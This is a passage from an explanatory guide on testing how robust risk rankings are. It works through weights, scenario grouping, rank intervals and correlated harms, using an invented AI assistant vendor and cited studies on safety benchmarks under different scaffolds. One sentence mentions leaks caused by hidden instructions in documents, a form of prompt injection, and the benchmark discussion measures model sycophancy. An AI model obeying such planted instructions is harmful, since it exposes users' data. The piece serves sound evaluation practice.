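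### Weights and aggregation rules

Many tests of weights change them only slightly. *A Data-Driven Framework for Identifying and Prioritizing RPA Opportunities in Healthcare Processes* (2026) ranks 20 healthcare processes for automation using five weighted criteria. In 2,000 trials, the researchers changed each weight randomly by up to 20%. On average, 97.7% of the original top five stayed in the top five, and the full ranking had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the original. The top group was more stable than the full ranking, which is reassuring if the budget covers five processes. But the weights came from the literature rather than a survey of hospital staff, who might disagree with them by much more than 20%.

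In the invented case, the result depends on the range of weights tested. If the vendor gives all three harms equal weight and then varies each weight by up to 20%, B overtakes A in 10% of trials and C never does. If each weight can be anything from half to double its original value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, B overtakes A in 35% of trials and C does in 20%. An analyst should therefore base the range on how far reasonable people disagree about the weights.

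Small changes in scores can alter the ranking when the top items are close. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a study of hazards in electric air taxis, varied the experts' scores by up to 10% over 1,000 simulations, and the hazards ranked first and second swapped places.

Changing the rule for combining scores is often a harder test than changing the weights. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, tested its results with random weights, equal weights and geometric averages. Geometric averages changed the ranks most, especially with equal weights, because many countries have zero or low scores on some measures and a geometric average penalises those heavily. The random weights were a gentler test because they were closer to the index's own weights, which give AI policy six times as much influence as civil society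 engagement.

### Where one scenario ends and another begins

Suppose the vendor splits "data leak" into leaks through email, shared files, chat answers and connected apps, with an expected harm of $0.2m each. Deletions, at $0.6m, now rank second, above all four kinds of leak, even though nothing about the assistant or its customers has changed. If the vendor instead combines leaks and deletions into "permission failures", that category ranks first at $1.4m.

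This makes a ranking easy to manipulate, but people can also skew it by accident. A team with three security engineers and one expert on account advice will probably describe more kinds of leak than of wrong advice. Each description might be useful for testing, because leaks through email and chat may need different prompts, but the best categories for testing needn't be the best for ranking.

Categories in published rankings can be just as debatable. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities overlap with weapons and cyberattacks, and another team could reasonably have merged them. The researchers also warn that small changes to their definitions of severity could move individual risks across the 10% line for catastrophic harm, so the count of 18 risks above that line partly depends on where they drew it.

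There are several remedies:

- **Group scenarios by common cause.** The four kinds of leak belong together if one fault in the permission layer produces them all. If email leaks come from an unrelated fault, they should have their own row.
- **Use one rule for the level of detail.** For example, the vendor could give each fault that it would repair separately its own row.
- **Rank the harms again with a broader and a narrower list.** If an item is in the top few only with one of the lists, the analyst should say so.
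- **Compare mitigations.** A repair that prevents 80% of leaks and deletions saves $1.12m a year whether the vendor describes them as one scenario, two or five.

Comparing mitigations is the most reliable remedy because the harm each one prevents adds up to the same total however the vendor divides the scenarios. Grouping by cause is harder when a harm needs two faults at once. If a leak happens only when a document contains hidden instructions and the permission layer also fails, repairing either fault would prevent it. The vendor should count that leak once in the total harm but include it when estimating how much harm each repair would prevent.

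### Safety scores under different scaffolds

A ranking can also depend on the conditions of the test. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested how far models' safety scores change with the *scaffold*, the software that organises a model's work on a task. The study compared six models in four set-ups:

- a direct question
- a loop in which the model reasons and can use simple tools
- a draft that a second copy of the model criticises
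- "map-reduce", which splits a task into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the answers.

Four benchmarks tested each model for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether it refuses the right requests. Gringras analysed 60,112 scored answers after excluding one model's sycophancy results, which came from the wrong version of the model.

Averaged across all results, the tool loop and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. The effects varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Opus was the least sycophantic of the five models when asked directly but ranked third with map-reduce.

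Some of the change comes from the test itself. Map-reduce removed the answer options from most of the sub-questions, so the model was often answering a different kind of question. When Gringras put the options back for a sample of bias and truthfulness questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Whether the models' behaviour changed or only its measurement did, their ranking in one set-up is a weak guide to their ranking in another.

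To find out whether a combined score could still rank the models reliably, Gringras calculated a *generalizability coefficient*:

G = variance from stable differences between models / (that variance + error variance in the models' average scores)

G ranges from 0, where the models' average scores contain no information about stable differences between them, to 1, where their relative positions would hold with other scaffolds and benchmarks of the same kind. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

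Most of the unreliability came from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another. This interaction between model and benchmark made up about 58.8% of the random variance in the reliability analysis, but only 1.9% of the variance in a separate breakdown of individual answers. One reason is that 77.6% of the variance in that breakdown lies between answers from the same model, scaffold and benchmark, and most of this averages out when the scores are combined. The 58.8% figure is therefore more relevant for ranking models by their average scores, and the 1.9% figure for predicting a single answer.

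Gringras concludes that a single combined safety score is not a defensible basis for deciding whether to deploy a model, and recommends publishing a table of results for each benchmark and set-up. The evidence supports this, but mainly because the score's reliability is so uncertain. Only five models had complete results for the calculation, and the interval around the reliability estimate includes values that would count as very good. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, but the interval still included zero. More testing would probably help, since Gringras projects a G of 0.51 with eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks.

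The study ranks models, not harms, but the same problem could affect the invented vendor's ranking. If the vendor tests leaks with direct questions and deletions in a multi-step workflow, the difference in failure rates could come from the set-ups. It should test both in the set-up that customers use, and repeat the ranking in any other common set-up.

Gringras also used a *specification curve*, which repeats an analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices and reports all the results. Three choices of benchmarks, three of models and two ways of handling unreadable answers gave 18 combinations. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18. The tool loop had a smaller effect, which was significant in 12. A vendor could vary its estimates, weights and scenario lists in the same way, and report the share of combinations in which each harm stays in the top two.

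### Confidence intervals for ranks

When the estimates come from test data, statistical methods can show which ranks the data supports. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, explain a method that compares every pair of items and counts the differences that are statistically significant. Applied to harms, with the largest ranked first, it gives:

Highest possible rank = 1 + number of harms that are significantly larger

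Lowest possible rank = total number of harms − number that are significantly smaller

For example, if two of ten harms are significantly larger than leaks and five are significantly smaller, leaks could rank anywhere from third to fifth.

The tests have to allow for the number of comparisons. A list of 24 risks has 276 pairs, so if all the risks were equal and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 14 pairs would appear to differ. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) shows how to produce intervals that are likely to be right for every item at once. An analyst interested in the whole list needs these, but one interested only in the rank of leaks can use a narrower interval for that item.

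*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes free software that calculates both kinds of interval. The software can also list the items that could belong in the top few, which is closer to the vendor's question. This list is usually longer than the number of places. The software accounts for correlated errors between estimates, which can matter a great deal. In the example with a log-SD of 0.7, a simple one-sided 5% test would separate wrong advice from deletions only if their errors had a correlation of at least 0.90, and from leaks only if the correlation was at least 0.98. At a correlation of 0.8, any of the three could still be the largest harm.

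Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a cruder method because it ignores this correlation. The overlapping intervals in Saeri and colleagues' survey therefore suggest that the order may be unsettled but don't prove it.

The result also depends on what the analyst counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini used results for 15 models on 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of each prompt. When they treated all 570,000 answers from each model as separate observations, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated each subject as one observation, many of the models' intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The first analysis supports conclusions only about those questions, while the second supports conclusions about new subjects of the same kind.

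The vendor would face this choice if it tested 100 customers' set-ups with the same 200 triggers. It would have 20,000 results, but only 200 observations for estimating how the harms would rank under new triggers.

A common alternative is the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data and ranks the items in each one. It is easy to do, but it can fail when items are nearly equal, which is when the analyst most needs an interval. In simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Intervals from pairwise tests stayed at 98% even with ties. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) finds the same weakness and suggests drawing samples smaller than the original data, which gives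 wider and more accurate intervals.

Large datasets create the opposite problem, because a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting an *indifference margin* and testing whether the difference exceeds it. The vendor might decide that a gap of less than $0.1m a year is too small to affect its plans.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of a pair "statistically resolved" if the interval for the difference excludes zero, and "unresolved" otherwise. The vendor could report that wrong advice, leaks and deletions are an unresolved group, and that all three rank above some much smaller harm. Managers can then choose within the group by cost or convenience. The intervals don't account for mistakes in the weights or the scenario boundaries, so the analyst has to test those separately.

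### Testing the dependence

Analysts rarely know the correlation between harms, but they can calculate the correlation at which their decision would change, then check whether the evidence rules it out.

Staged release of permission updates costs $0.1m a year and turns a $140m disaster into a $1.4m one. By expected harm alone, it is worth buying if the chance of such a faulty update is above about 0.07% a year, or once in 1,400 years. That chance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07 between leaks at different customers. Five years of logs without a faulty update would exclude only yearly chances above about 45%, so the logs can't justify rejecting the staged release. The way the updates work might provide better evidence. If customers already install them on different days and the vendor would notice a fault within hours, the chance that one update harms everyone could be far below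 0.07%.

Some thresholds are so low that no evidence could show the correlation is below them. If the vendor counts a dollar of SD as half as bad as a dollar of expected harm, leaks rank above wrong advice once the correlation exceeds about 0.0036. If that correlation came from ordinary variation between years, the number of leaks would have an SD of about 6.7 a year, compared with 3.1 if leaks were independent. About six years of logs with typical independent results would be enough to tell the two apart. But a fault that hit every customer once in 28,000 years would produce the same correlation, and nobody could rule that out. The vendor should then ask whether it wants such a rare event to determine its priorities, or whether it should use a different score.

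The analyst should also try more than one pattern of dependence, since harms that occur together in a rare disaster can have the same correlation as harms that rise together in occasional bad years. If the decision changes between plausible patterns and no available evidence shows which is right, the best option may be a mitigation that works well in all of them. At equal cost, the permission repair does, so the vendor can start it without knowing whether leaks or wrong advice should rank first.

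### Signs of a failed assessment

A reviewer can find many problems without repeating the whole analysis. These are the main signs to look for:

- **Unexplained weights.** The assessment should give a reason for each weight and state how far it would have to change to alter the top few. Equal weights need a reason too.
- **Untested independence.** If the analyst multiplied probabilities or added variances as though the harms were unrelated, the reviewer should ask at what correlation the decision would change.
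- **Ranks without intervals.** A list numbered from 1 to 20 with no sign of which positions are uncertain almost certainly claims too much.
- **A convenient test range.** Changing every input by 10% is a weak test if the estimates could be wrong by a factor of four.
- **Scenarios of very different breadth.** The reviewer can merge the narrow ones that share a cause and see whether the order changes.
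- **Labels that hide large differences.** Rozell warns about top categories with no upper limit. If "high" means a death rate above 20%, threats that kill 21% and 90% of their victims get the same label.
- **Nobody read the raw results.** In a side experiment by Gringras, a scoring program sometimes mistook the word "I" for a multiple-choice answer, which helped create an apparent gap of 48 percentage points between two agent frameworks. Correcting the mistake reduced the gap to 15. The specification curve didn't detect the error, and Gringras found it only by reading the answers.
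- **No comparison with what happened later.** Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage when yearly records, measured consistently, show no increase. The analyst should then revise the model's inputs, and the reviewer should ask to see the earlier predictions.
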